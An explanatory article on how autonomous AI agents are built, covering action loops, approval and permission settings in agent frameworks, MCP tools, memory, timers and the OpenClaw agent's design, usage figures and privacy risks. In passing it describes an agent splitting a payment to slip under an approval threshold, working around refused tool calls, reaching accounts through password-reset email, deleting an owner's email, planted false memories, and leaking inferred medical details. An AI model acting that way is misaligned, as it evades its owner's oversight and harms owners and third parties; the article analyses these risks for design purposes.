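# Autonomous AI agents that combine language models, tools and personal data: how they work, what can go wrong, and how widely they are used

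## What is an autonomous action loop?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) placed inside software that lets it take actions and use the results to choose its next step. Agents write and test code, browse the web and handle customer-service requests. With access to someone's accounts, they can also run errands for that person.

For example, an agent that handles a small firm's bills might start when a supplier emails an invoice for €480. Software gives the language model the email, the owner's standing instruction to pay routine invoices from known suppliers, and a list of available operations. The model writes a request to look up earlier payments to this supplier. Ordinary software runs the search, finds four payments in the past year, all of similar size and to the same account number, and adds them to the model's input. The model compares these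 with the invoice, finds nothing odd, and requests a transfer, which the bank carries out. The model then marks the invoice as paid and stops, and the owner may not learn of the payment until she reads her bank statement.

In this example, the search and the transfer are *tools*, and each structured request the model writes to use one is a *tool call*. The *context* is everything the model receives at a given step, including the email, the instruction, the search result and its own earlier requests. *Memory* is information that the software stores outside the model and loads into the context later, such as a note that this supplier changed banks in May. The software around the model is the *orchestration framework*, or *harness*, which runs the cycle, supplies tools and memory, and applies permissions. Because the model can reach the bank only through the harness, *Emerging Security Practices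 for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the harness as a natural point for monitoring and enforcement.

An *action loop* is a repeated cycle in which an agent reads the context, chooses an action, has software execute it and receives the result. It is an *end-to-end autonomous loop* if it carries a task from start to real-world effect and no person approves the individual actions, as in the invoice example.

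The same invoice could be handled by a chatbot, a fixed workflow or an agent. With a chatbot, the owner pastes in the invoice, asks if the amount looks right and pays the bill herself. With a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the steps in advance. The model extracts the amount and account number, and the software compares them with the last payment. If the account matches and the amount is within ten per cent, the software pays the bill; otherwise it forwards the email to the owner. The model reads the invoice but doesn't choose what happens next. With an agent, the model chooses the steps, including ones no programmer specified. If it finds a new account number, it might search the mailbox for a letter announcing the change, write to the supplier, or pay anyway.

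*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, makes the same distinction. Workflows run models and tools through "predefined code paths", while the models in agents "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The boundary is blurry, because the guide counts as a workflow a pattern in which a central model decides how to split up a task, hands the parts to other models and combines the results. Either kind of system can run unattended or ask a person for approval before each step, but nobody can list an agent's steps in advance. The guide advises developers to use the simplest design that works, because agents cost more to run and their errors can compound.

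There is no agreed definition of "agent". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a blog post about the Anthropic guide of the same name, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their meaning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the term has no settled definition and applies it broadly to systems that use external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. By that definition, a chatbot that searches the web is an agent. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products by Leon Staufer and colleagues, used a narrower definition. A system had to choose its own tools, be able to change things outside itself, and make at least three tool calls in a row on its own. A figure for how many firms "use agents" therefore means little without knowing which definition it is based on.

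### Four questions

A system's name is less informative than what starts it, what it can read, what it can change, and who approves its actions.

| | Chat assistant with web search | Coding agent that asks before each command | Background agent with mailbox and payment access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A user's question | A user's request | A new email, or a timer |
| What can it read? | The conversation and public web pages | The project's files and the output of commands | The mailbox, including whatever strangers send, and past payments |
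| What can it change? | Nothing beyond its own answer | Files, and anything else a command can reach | The bank balance, the mailbox and, by sending email, other people's inboxes |
| Who approves? | Nobody approves the searches; the user decides what to do with the answer | The user, command by command | Nobody, or the owner above a set sum |

The chat assistant already runs an action loop without approval when it searches, reads, and searches again. Few people mind, because the loop changes nothing outside the conversation. Autonomous loops clearly exist if the term includes loops that only gather information.

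The coding agent may well be able to do more damage than the invoice agent, since a single command can wipe a disk, but a person must approve each command. Without that approval, the risk would be very different, even with the same model and tools. The background agent also differs in the first row, because nobody has to be present when it starts and a stranger can trigger it by sending an email.

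### A scale for the fourth question

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They illustrate every level with the same agent, tools and request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

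At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent summarises a page or completes a line of code on demand. At level 2 the user and agent are *collaborators* who agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any moment. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work but asks for preferences and expert advice, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it meets something it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, a dead end or a consequential action that needs approval. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

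At level 4, the user is an "approver" who approves only exceptions. The coding agent in the table asks for approval constantly, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' example of low autonomy, an agent that must consult its user before each action. An invoice agent that asks only about sums over €1,000 is at level 4. On a day when no bill exceeds €1,000, it runs from email to payment with no person involved, so an end-to-end autonomous loop does not require level 5.

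Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has the reverse. An autonomy level is therefore not a measure of danger, since the unsupervised calculator agent is harmless. The test they propose for assigning levels separates autonomy from capability less clearly. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5, and if it fails, the evaluator adds more and more user help until it succeeds. A stronger model in an unchanged harness would therefore get a higher level.

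Such scales are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng's levels and traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a better-known example.

The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys the field and includes both Feng's scale and one by Morris and colleagues. The AI acts as a consultant at level 2 of Morris's scale, whereas the user takes that role at level 3 of Feng's. "Fully autonomous" also has more than one meaning. The survey repeats a judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and it includes a scale whose top level requires a system that can perform all tasks without oversight.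 Feng's top level requires only that the user cannot intervene in the task at hand, which is consistent with Staufer and colleagues already placing some browser agents at levels 4 to 5.

### From ReAct to AutoGPT, 2022 to 2023

The loop took its familiar form in October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between reasoning and acting. The paper credits an earlier robotics system, Inner Monologue, as the first closed loop of this sort. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on the context *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*), which is all the observations and actions so far. *ReAct* added the idea of counting a written *thought* as an action too. A thought doesn't change the outside world or produce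 an observation, but it joins the context and so affects the next choice.

To answer questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. The researchers cut runs off after seven steps on one set of questions and five on the other, because they found that more steps did not help. On questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, the loop got 27.4% right, slightly fewer than the same model reasoning without lookups (29.4%). But in a text game about household chores, it finished 71% of tasks with the best prompt, against 45% for a version that acted without writing thoughts. The model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues deliberately gave it no way to change anything real. It could not edit Wikipedia, and the shop in one of their tests sold no real goods.

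*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, success in tasks such as the household game depended on worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems, and interleaving thought and action helped little. These results undercut the claim that the format made models better planners, but the loop still works as a way to connect a model to tools, which is what developers adopted it for.

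LangChain, a software library first released in the same month as ReAct, gave programmers a ready-made version of the loop. Its developers wrote in early documentation that the most powerful applications would "be data-aware", connecting a language model to other sources of data, and "be agentic", meaning that they "allow a language model to interact with its environment". These two properties correspond to the second and third of the four questions, what a system can read and what it can change. The developers named personal assistants, a category that includes the invoice agent, as the main use of the library. They said that such assistants need to take actions, remember interactions and know about the user's data.

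In spring 2023, two hobby-scale projects removed the limits on how long the loop could run. Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). His company, Significant Gravitas, promised on the project's page, *Auto-GPT*, that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who had tried to automate the founding of a company, wrote BabyAGI at about the same time. BabyAGI kept a to-do list. It took the first task, had the model work on it, stored the result, asked the model for new tasks based on that result and the overall objective, reordered the list and repeated these steps without end. The original version did not act on its answers, but other developers added that ability within weeks.

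Auto-GPT produced little useful work. Richards's company itself called it "just an experiment", doubtful in real business settings and expensive to run. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware who wanted a website for a company got generic text without facts, because the program could not ask what the company did. It asked only for permission to take its next step, so the session was not very autonomous. Some people still gave it access to personal data right away. In April 2023 Joshua Browder, chief executive of the consumer-service firm DoNotPay, announced that he had connected AutoGPT to his bank, credit report and email and was $217.85 up. New Atlas' *The insane promise* treated the announcement as marketing, which seems right, and the sum is poor evidence of what the program could do. But the announcement does show that people quickly thought of connecting an open-ended loop to someone's money.

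*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) provided a better measure, with 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps of searching, reading files and calculating. People got 92% right. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 15% with tools that the researchers picked for it. AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 pick its own tools, did worse than GPT-4 with no tools on the easier two of the three difficulty levels. One of the researchers worked at AutoGPT, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation, but the team suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly to blame.

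Since then the models have improved far more than the loop has changed. In 2024 Schluntz and Zhang described agents as models that use tools in a loop based on feedback, a description that also fits ReAct. In October 2025 the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a score of 64.8% on GAIA for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with no person choosing the tools. The comparison with 15% is rough, because the later test used only the 165 questions whose answers are public, and some of those may have been in the training data. Still, leakage alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The harnesses also do more now. LangChain's 2026 reference page offers agents that plan, work with files and start other agents to handle parts of a task.

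However, GAIA measures how well an agent reads information. It leaves out any task that would require an agent to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, because testing such tasks on live websites would mean spamming those sites. An agent's owner can learn something from its score about how well it will find the earlier payments to a supplier, but very little about how safely it will send the next one.

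## How does software turn a language model into something that acts?

A language model can only produce text, so the harness has to turn that text into actions. The model also retains nothing between calls, so the harness must resend any earlier information the model needs.

### One turn of the loop

The harness starts a turn by assembling the context, which includes a description of each available tool. A description might look like this (the details here and below are fictional, and real formats have more fields):

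```
{"name": "send_transfer",
 "description": "Pay a supplier by bank transfer. Cannot be undone.",
 "parameters": {"account": "text", "amount": "number", "reference": "text"}}
```

The model then writes a reply, which may contain plain text, one or more tool calls with their parameters filled in, or both. The harness checks whether each call is allowed, runs the matching function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and OpenAI's *Running agents*, two guides for programmers, describe essentially the same cycle, which fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

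```
approval = "ask"      # change to "never" and no person is consulted

context = instructions + tool descriptions + supplier's email
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply has no tool call: stop and return reply
    for each call in reply:
        if approval == "ask" and not person_agrees(call):    # HUMAN APPROVAL
            result = "refused"
        else:
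            result = run(call)
        add result to context
    if turns or spending have reached the limit: stop with an error
```

The model is used in only one of these lines, `reply = model(context)`, where it chooses which tool to request and what to write in the request. Code does the rest, including the approval check, which a developer can switch off by changing the first line. That change makes the program an end-to-end autonomous loop, even though the model, tools and instructions stay the same.

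In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's software development kit for building agents, the corresponding setting is `permission_mode="bypassPermissions"`. Developers using TypeScript must also set the `allowDangerouslySkipPermissions` flag. Anthropic advises developers to use this mode only where the agent can't affect systems they care about.

In Anthropic's kit, the one approval line stands for six steps. The kit runs each call through the developer's own check functions, then rules that forbid calls, rules that always require asking, the general permission mode, rules that allow calls, and finally a function that can ask a person. In bypass mode, the fourth step approves nearly every call that reaches it, so the last step rarely runs. The list of allowed tools means "approve these without asking" and does not limit other tools, so a developer who lists only a file-reading tool and also turns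 on bypass mode has restricted nothing.

Refusing a tool call doesn't end the loop either. It blocks only that call, and the model can still pursue the same goal in another way. The model receives the refusal as the call's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't continue. OpenAI lets developers write the refusal message themselves. In its example, someone has asked an agent to delete a company's main database, and the developer uses the message to tell the model to ask for confirmation or propose something safer.

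### The invoice, call by call

Suppose that the supplier's bill for €480 arrives as an attachment. The model first asks to open it:

```
request   {"tool": "read_attachment", "file": "invoice_2291.pdf"}
result    {"amount": 480.00, "account": "...4417", "due": "30 October"}
```

The model decided to read the file. Code confirmed that the agent has access to it and extracted the text. Next, the model wants to know whether the bill is normal for this supplier:

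```
request   {"tool": "search_payments", "supplier": "Harlow Print", "months": 12}
result    four payments, from 465.00 to 490.00, all to account ...4417
```

The database query is ordinary code and will return the same four payments every time. The model chose to look back twelve months, and it also judges whether €480 counts as "routine". The owner used that word in her instruction, but no line of code defines it. The model concludes that the bill is routine and asks to pay it:

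```
request   {"tool": "send_transfer", "account": "...4417", "amount": 480.00,
           "reference": "2291"}
result    {"error": "no reply from the bank after 30 seconds"}
```

Before running this call, code compares the amount with the €1,000 above which the owner wants to be asked. The comparison is arithmetic, so nothing in the supplier's email can talk the software out of it (although a model could split a €1,400 bill into two payments of €700, unless the programmer thought of that). The payment goes to the bank, but the bank's answer gets lost on the way back. The error message doesn't reveal whether the money has moved, so the model checks:

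```
request   {"tool": "search_payments", "reference": "2291"}
result    one payment, 480.00, to account ...4417, completed
```

The code did not require the model to check before trying again, and a harness with automatic retries might have tried again before the model could check. LangChain offers an optional component that repeats failed tool calls after increasing delays. This is sensible for a search, but in this case it could pay the supplier twice. The usual protection is to make the operation *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. A bank could do this by ignoring a second transfer with the same reference.

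```
request   {"tool": "mark_paid", "invoice": "2291"}
result    {"ok": true}
```

The model then writes "Invoice 2291 is paid." The reply contains no tool call, so the code ends the run.

### When does the loop stop?

OpenAI treats a reply as final if it has the expected type of text and contains no tool calls. Anthropic's kit labels a run `success` if it ends normally. These rules concern the form of the reply, so if the model had written "Invoice 2291 is paid" straight after its second call, the loop would have ended in the same way, even though the supplier had not been paid. A refusal can also count as a final answer, and LangChain has another optional component that raises an error when this happens.

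Developers can also limit the number of turns or the amount spent. Anthropic's kit sets neither limit by default, so a run continues until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but notes that a prompt such as "improve this codebase" can lead to a long run, and it recommends setting a budget for agents in real use. Spending can still exceed that budget because the software can count the cost of a reply only after it arrives. The excess can include the cost of that reply and whatever any sub-agents spend before they stop.

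A turn limit can stop a run before the task is finished. The invoice run needs six turns, one for each of the five calls and one for the closing sentence. With a limit of three, it would end just after the transfer. The supplier would have the money, but the invoice would still appear unpaid in the next run. Turn limits control cost, but somebody still has to check what an interrupted agent left half done.

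Developers must also choose what happens when a tool call fails. If the model writes a request that the software can't parse, OpenAI's kit may raise an error in the program. LangChain's optional error handler sends the model a message when a tool fails, and the model can then try something else. This makes the agent more robust, but it also lets the model work around a fault that a person might have wanted to know about.

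### Connecting tools through MCP

The invoice agent's developer could write each tool herself, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, lets her use tools that other people have written. In MCP, a *server* is a program that offers tools, such as one that an accounting service runs for its customers. A *client* is the part of the harness that connects to the server, requests its list of tools and passes on the model's calls. MCP standardises the format of these exchanges, so the accounting service can write a single server that works with every agent that supports MCP.

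The harness puts each tool's name, description and list of parameters into the model's context as text. The model has already learned to write requests that fit such descriptions, so it can use an accounting tool released this morning without new training. But whoever writes a tool's description can influence what the model does, and a server can change its list of tools at any time.

MCP gives the harness little help in judging a tool. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, point out that its labels for tools are minimal and optional, and that the standard advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Their example is an imaginary calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment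 in its email to colleagues. Each tool works correctly, but the information leaks because all tool results enter the same context, where any of them can influence the next call.

Doshi and colleagues propose requiring servers to label what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Ordinary code could then stop private data from reaching the email tool, however the model words its request. They checked the idea in a mathematical model of the protocol but have not shown it in a working agent. It also depends on accurate labels, and they acknowledge that ensuring this would take some further guarantee if anyone can publish a tool.

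Adding more tools can make an agent worse at choosing between them. The model selects a tool by matching descriptions to the task, so each near-duplicate makes a wrong choice more likely. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of 1,470 servers, found 32 that offered a tool named "search". If an agent uses two of these servers, the name doesn't identify which tool is meant. OpenAI's kit raises an error in that case, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a prefix to each name. Distinct but similar names, such as "web_search", "websearch" and "search_web", can also be confusing.

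At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and suggested fewer than 20. Microsoft also cites a study in which large tool sets cut the performance of some models by up to 85%. Newer models probably cope better, but two tools with the same name are still a problem however good the model is. To reduce the load, Anthropic's kit now leaves most MCP tool descriptions out of the context until the model searches for them.

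Microsoft's survey found that many MCP servers return errors as ordinary text without setting the flag that marks a failed call. Of 5,983 results without the flag, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 as describing an error. One tool for finding academic papers responded with "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." The share is probably lower in normal use, since the researchers lacked logins for many of the services. An automatic retry that relies on the flag would miss these failures, so the model would have to detect them from the text.

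### When the context fills up

The context grows with every turn because the harness keeps each request and result in it. Some tools fill it quickly. The median tool in Microsoft's survey returned 98 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the tool with the longest results averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 could process at once.

When the context approaches its limit, Anthropic's kit *compacts* it, replacing older messages with a summary and keeping the latest exchanges. Code determines when this happens, but what the summary includes is a matter of judgement. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

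An owner might start a long session by writing, "Pay routine invoices, but ask me if a supplier's account number has changed." By the eightieth invoice, a summary might have shortened this to "pay routine invoices". The agent would then pay into a changed account without asking, and no error would appear. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose an instruction but gives no figure for how often this happens.

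Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness includes with every request, which is a simple form of memory. Putting this rule in code would be even safer, because a function that compares account numbers before each transfer runs outside the context, so summarizing the context can't remove it.

OpenAI lets developers write their own function to trim the context. An example in its guide keeps only the instructions and the last five items. If each request and each result counts as an item, the invoice agent would have lost the email and the attachment by the time it marked the bill as paid.

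*Sub-agents* are another way to save space. The model requests one through a tool call. The harness then starts a second loop with a fresh context and returns only the sub-agent's final reply to the first loop. An agent with sixty invoices to pay could give each one to a sub-agent and read sixty short reports. However, a report such as "paid, nothing unusual" might leave out a doubtful judgement, and the main agent would not see it. OpenAI's kit also offers a *handoff*, in which a second agent takes over the run. For example, a general inbox agent might hand a bill to an agent that specialises in payments.

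Approval is more complicated when an agent delegates work to sub-agents. In Anthropic's kit, sub-agents inherit the bypass mode from the main agent, and Anthropic cautions that they may behave with less restraint because their instructions can differ. Inheritance can also make an agent safer, because a main agent that may only plan can't avoid a review by delegating the work to sub-agents, which may only plan too. OpenAI passes approval requests from nested agents up to the outermost run for the application to handle. However, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that automatic checks on input apply only to the first agent in a chain, and checks on output only to the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put a check next to the tool that has the real-world effect.

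### Three frameworks and their defaults

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building an agent as a network of steps, runs the same basic loop as the two companies' kits. The three differ in their default behavior.

| | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Denies calls that need approval if nobody has arranged a way to give it; many read-only calls need none | Pauses for tools that the developer has marked | Pauses where the developer has written an `interrupt()` |
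| State | Saves the session to disk; resuming it restores the full context | The developer resends the history, stores it in a database or leaves it with OpenAI | Needs a component that saves progress before it can pause and resume |
| Stopping | No limit on turns or spending | Raises an error if the run exceeds its turn limit | Has a step limit, which one setting raises |

A developer who connects a bank account and forgets to set up approval would get different results depending on the software. Anthropic's kit would deny a transfer, while LangGraph would send it. OpenAI's kit would presumably send it too, since OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes approval as something a tool has to declare. However, Anthropic's kit is more permissive about stopping, so none of the three is the most cautious in every respect.

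All three can pause a run, save it and resume it much later, so the owner could approve a payment the next morning. But the software only needs an answer from the developer's program, and it can't check whether a person gave that answer. A short example in OpenAI's guide prints "Approval required" and then approves the call in the next line of code. This is surely meant as a placeholder, but a developer who copied it would have a program that approves calls without asking anyone.

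Resuming a paused agent can cause errors. When a LangGraph run resumes, it restarts the current step from the beginning and repeats any code that came before the pause. If a programmer put a transfer and then a request for approval in the same step, the agent would pay before asking and pay again after the owner answered. LangChain tells developers to place such actions after the pause. It also advises them to check prices, stock and rules again after a long wait, because these may have changed since the person gave approval.

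## How do personal data, memory and timers keep an agent running?

The loop in the previous section ends when the invoice is paid. To handle the next invoice without a new request, the agent needs *connectors* to access the owner's accounts, *memory* to keep a record of what it learned last time, and *triggers* to start each run. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that became popular in early 2026, has all three, and its developers document them in detail.

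### What OpenClaw is

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. He first called it Warelay and later Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's lawyers objected, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw, writing on the project's website that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue". In February he said he was joining OpenAI and, as Willison (2026) noted, planned to hand the project to an independent foundation.

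Version 2.0 followed on 30 August, with contributions from 933 developers, according to InfoQ (2026). Its installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and for language models already on the user's computer, so users have less to set up by hand.

OpenClaw runs on a laptop, a home server or a rented cloud server, and its user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five parts. The *gateway* stays connected to the chat apps and passes each message to the right conversation. The *runtime* runs the action loop. The other parts are the tools, the stored conversations and the add-on *skills*. Only the gateway has to run all day, because the model does nothing until the runtime calls it.

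A skill is a folder containing a text file that explains how to do a job with the tools the agent already has. The folder may also contain scripts and reference files. For example, an invoice skill might tell the model to compare each bill with the supplier's last four payments. Users can download skills written by strangers, whose text then becomes part of the agent's instructions. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise the software for loading add-ons without strict checks for tampering.

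### Connectors

To connect a mailbox, the owner usually logs in to her email provider and agrees to a list of permissions. The provider then gives the agent's software a *token*, a long string of characters that the software includes with each request. The agent never receives her password, and she can cancel the token later.

The token also limits what the agent can do. Google, for example, lets software request permission to read Gmail but not to send or delete email. If the agent's token covers only reading, Google's servers will refuse a request to send an email, however the model words it. An agent with write permission can destroy data by mistake. In one well-known case, an OpenClaw agent deleted email that its owner wanted to keep.

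Developers can also put the limit in the prompt, but this is a weaker safeguard. In a guide to ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, OpenAI suggests a job that runs every weekday at 9 a.m., reads the day's meetings in Google Calendar and related emails in Gmail, and writes a short brief for each meeting. The prompt includes the limit "without sending messages or changing events". The model will probably comply, but if the Gmail and Calendar connectors also have write permission, only this instruction stops it from answering an email.

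Read permission can be risky too. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read a mailbox and use a browser could in principle get into accounts that its owner never connected to it.

OpenClaw can also work without tokens by using a browser where the owner is already logged in. The website then can't easily distinguish the agent from the owner, and the agent can do nearly everything the owner can. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) gives this as one reason the software appeals to Chinese companies. Large enterprises in China have an average of more than 150 separate computer systems, and around 60% of these are old ones that other software can't connect to. OpenClaw can click through their screens as an employee would. This takes 15 to 30 seconds per step, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for an agent with a proper connection, and it doesn't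 allow separate permissions for reading and writing.

### Memory

OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files, which the owner can open and correct. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes `USER.md`, which holds the owner's preferences, and `MEMORY.md`, which holds lasting facts and decisions. The software loads both at the start of a session. The agent also writes daily notes. A new session loads today's and yesterday's, and the model can search for older ones. If the owner has set up the necessary service, the search matches meaning as well as exact words, so a query about bank details could find a note that mentions only an account number.

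Before OpenClaw compacts a long conversation into a summary, it runs an extra, hidden turn that reminds the model to save anything important. This should make the agent less likely to lose an instruction, although the model still has to recognise it as important.

A scheduled process that the developers call *dreaming* later moves some of the daily notes into `MEMORY.md`. To qualify, a note must have a high enough score, and searches must have retrieved it often enough and for sufficiently varied queries. The process excludes material from untrusted sources. These thresholds are a sensible way to select useful notes, but a false note can also meet them.

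The invoice agent might misread a blurry scan and note that Harlow Print's account number now ends in 4471, not 4417. The mistake would affect only one payment if the agent had no memory, but with memory, it would find the note every time it checked a Harlow Print invoice, and each search would make the note look more useful. Jin and colleagues warn that errors in stored state can affect later behaviour in this way, even in other chat apps or with other users. An attacker can also plant a false note deliberately.

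Permissions are especially risky to store as memories. An owner about to travel might write, "Pay anything from Harlow Print this week without asking." If the agent records only that it may pay Harlow Print without asking, the one-week permission becomes permanent. OpenClaw's developers recommend that such notes include who gave the permission and when it expires. They also warn that memory "does not enforce policy" and tell users to rely on the approval settings for firm limits.

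### Triggers

An agent's run can start at a set time or in response to an event. OpenClaw's *Automation* covers daily reports, one-off reminders, incoming email and signals from other online services. For email, OpenClaw can check the sender and then have a separate session read the message, which keeps the message out of the main conversation. Users can write *standing orders*, which give the agent permanent authority over a defined kind of work. The software adds these orders to every session, so when a trigger starts a run, the agent can do that work without a new request from the user.

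Unlike an event, a timer can start the agent when nothing has happened, so the agent needs a way to finish without bothering anyone. OpenClaw's periodic wake-up was originally called the *heartbeat*. In the May 2026 version described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the model read a checklist every 30 minutes and replied `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needed attention. The software then discarded the reply. By default, it also didn't send alerts to the owner's chat apps.

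OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the newer design, in which setup creates a job called "Proactive check" that can message the owner from the start. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
every 30 minutes:
    wait until the agent is idle
    if the checklist exists but is empty: skip this check
    context = main conversation + checklist
              + "Report only what needs attention; otherwise reply NO_REPLY."
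    reply = action_loop(context)
    if reply == "NO_REPLY": send nothing
    else: send reply to the owner
```

Suppose the timer fires at 8.30 a.m. and the checklist contains one line, "look for urgent unread email". The owner isn't using the agent, so the check starts at once. The model generates a request to search the mailbox, and the connector returns three unread messages. In one, Harlow Print threatens to stop deliveries on Friday because invoice 2274 is unpaid. The model searches its memory for the invoice and finds a note that the owner is disputing it, because half the order never arrived. It writes, "Harlow Print will stop deliveries on Friday over invoice 2274, which you are disputing. Do you want to reply?" The gateway sends this to the owner on WhatsApp.

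At 9 a.m. the timer fires again. The email is still unread, but the earlier alert is in the main conversation, so the model replies `NO_REPLY` and the owner gets no second alert. The developers have removed the code that suppressed duplicate alerts in the older heartbeat, so avoiding a repeat now depends more on the model's judgement.

The 8.30 run only sent a message, but the timer doesn't limit the agent to messages. With a payment tool and no approval rule, the agent could have paid the disputed invoice in the same run. The agent can also edit its own checklist during a check, which changes what it looks for next time.

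When the agent sends no message, the owner can't tell whether nothing important reached her inbox or the model misjudged an important email. OpenClaw records a crash as a failure, but a check in which the model wrongly answers `NO_REPLY` looks successful.

Frequent checks also use many tokens. A timer that fires every 30 minutes starts 48 runs a day. According to the May documentation, a check that includes the full conversation can use about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day. Starting a fresh session for each check reduces the number per check to 2,000–5,000, but the model then can't access the 8.30 alert when it runs at 9 a.m.

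OpenClaw also had an experimental feature that picked out commitments from conversations and raised them in later heartbeats. Version 2.0 removed it, so users now have to create reminders explicitly. Hermes, a rival agent from Nous Research, has a similar timer. The company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a prompt with an instruction to stop if nothing meaningful has changed, so that idle checks don't create unnecessary work.

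### How many people use OpenClaw?

Most public figures for OpenClaw's popularity count something other than active users. The largest growth has been in its stars on GitHub, the website that hosts its code. A star works much like a bookmark. OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars by the end of January 2026 and 247,000 by early March. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, put the number at about 389,000 in September.

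People can star software on GitHub without installing it, and they can buy stars. A French article, *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois*, reports that developers were suspicious of how quickly OpenClaw gained stars. Some users claimed that OpenClaw starred its own project during installation, but this is disputed.

OpenClaw's download figures depend heavily on which service is counted. In March 2026 the Openclaw Newsletter reported 1.5 million weekly downloads from npm, a large public library of software packages, but only 4,425 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, another installation service. By August, ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reported 4.7 million downloads in a week. The headline is surely wrong to equate downloads with people, because automated systems also download packages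 and every update can count again. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, so a computer that installed all of them would have added about three downloads a week.

The best figure for actual users comes from China, where five large cloud companies offered one-click installation within weeks. China Innovation Watch reported in March that over 100,000 people were using OpenClaw on one of Tencent's cloud services. Some of them may have tried it once and left it idle, but at least 100,000 people had likely set it up by then. The worldwide total is probably much higher, but neither stars nor downloads show how many people let it run every day.

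### What happens to privacy when one agent reads everything?

Combining information from separate accounts can reveal much more than any one account does. Suppose an owner's calendar shows an appointment with a Dr Amari every Thursday, her bank statement shows regular parking charges near a hospital, and her email shows that she asked a client to postpone a project. An agent that is only rescheduling a meeting might look up Dr Amari, learn that he is a cancer specialist, and infer that the owner is having treatment. The agent might then save this inference to memory, from which it could enter the context in later sessions, including one in which the agent writes to the client.

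Jin and colleagues list this combining of information from different contexts as one of their main concerns about OpenClaw. It can happen without an attacker, since the agent can infer something private while doing exactly what the owner asked.

The owner can accept this risk for herself, but much of the data belongs to other people. Jin and colleagues give "summarize my recent conversations and generate a to-do list" as an example of a useful request. To do this, the agent has to read what friends and coworkers wrote on WhatsApp or Slack. If a friend has written about his divorce, his message may go to the company that runs the language model. He doesn't know this and can't refuse. Deleting his message later won't necessarily remove it from the agent's notes.

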